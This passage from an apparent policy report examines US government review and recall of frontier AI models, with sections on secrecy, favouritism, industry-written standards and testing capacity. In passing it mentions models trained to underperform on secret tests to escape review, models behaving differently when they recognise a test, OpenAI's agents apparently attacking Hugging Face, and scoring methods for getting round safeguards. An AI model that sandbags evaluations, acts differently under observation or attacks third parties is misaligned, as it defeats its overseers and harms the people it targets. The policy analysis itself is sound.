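| Amodei's law | Falling behind other American laboratories | Need not wait | Foreign ones remain available; American ones could face tests before release |
| International pacing | Falling behind anyone who takes part and can be checked | Those who refuse or cheat could gain | Only future ones, if the agreement covers them |
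| Sanders and Casar bill | The American race to build superintelligence | Free to continue | Copies already published remain in use |

No proposal in the table can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Release rules can delay the next dangerous open-weight model, but for existing ones, the remaining option is to help defenders prepare.

The FRONTIER Act, one of the other bills before Congress, would put oversight of leading models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, told Nolan's magazine that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

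### Secrecy and favouritism

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, so the request is not partisan. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to keep some parts secret, but thought it had a clear duty to publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

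The best reason for secrecy is to protect the test. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, and attackers could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. But the administration has also kept secret who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it, and protecting the test does not justify that. In September it agreed to a deal with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records about the framework, but it later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

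Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to have the company designated a risk to military supply chains. Before the withdrawal, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but gave the NSA's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

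*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by Transformer in June, left open whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Two weeks later officials restrained OpenAI as well, and they soon gave Anthropic its models back, which counts against a simple vendetta. But Anthropic had received an order that took effect immediately, while OpenAI received a request. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders can't judge whether the models differed enough in danger to justify this.

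The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it lost its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A court could at least force officials to give reasons, though the case might outlast the restriction.

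### Rules written with the largest companies

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its August meetings. The large companies it invited know what officials want and can plan a launch around it. Anthropic had even closer contact, having worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed their approach.

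Nobody is sure whether smaller companies gain or lose by being left out. They face no 30-day wait, which helps them catch up. But customers might come to prefer models that sound government-approved, and only large closed models can be described that way. Much depends on whether hospitals, banks and government departments start to ask for such models.

The usual defence against capture is to exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold. Publishing the rules would help too, because rivals could object to provisions that suited only the largest firms. But officials will depend on the companies that sell leading models whatever the law says, because those companies employ the people who know most about the models' safeguards.

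After the withdrawal, Anthropic proposed a standard for scoring any method of getting round a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much ability the method unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on at least the first. This is a sensible way to decide when a flaw deserves a recall, and the government had no published alternative. But Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models too, so if officials adopt it unchanged, the industry will have written the test for recalling its own products.

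### Whether officials can judge a model

In June the government had little visible process for judging models. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and that the law did not require them to. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. He said CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was responsible for the technical assessment.

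According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department recalled a product whose protections its own specialists later praised. The specialists may have reached that view only after the recall, which would suggest that the department acted before they had finished their work.

Lack of time limits what officials can test as much as lack of skill does. A month is enough to measure how well a model finds software flaws, but probably not to find out whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that developers themselves have not solved.

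Still, the realistic alternative to government testing is to let companies judge their own models. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Government testers can compare models from different companies, and they know things about foreign hackers and military networks that no company does. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to block a release, recognised the unusual jump in hacking ability in the spring and published its measurements.

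Other researchers can check published measurements like these, but the Trump administration has reportedly told its evaluators to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) relayed the report in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, just over a week after Trump signed the order. If the report is accurate, officials have gained influence over releases while making it harder for anyone to see how well they use that influence.
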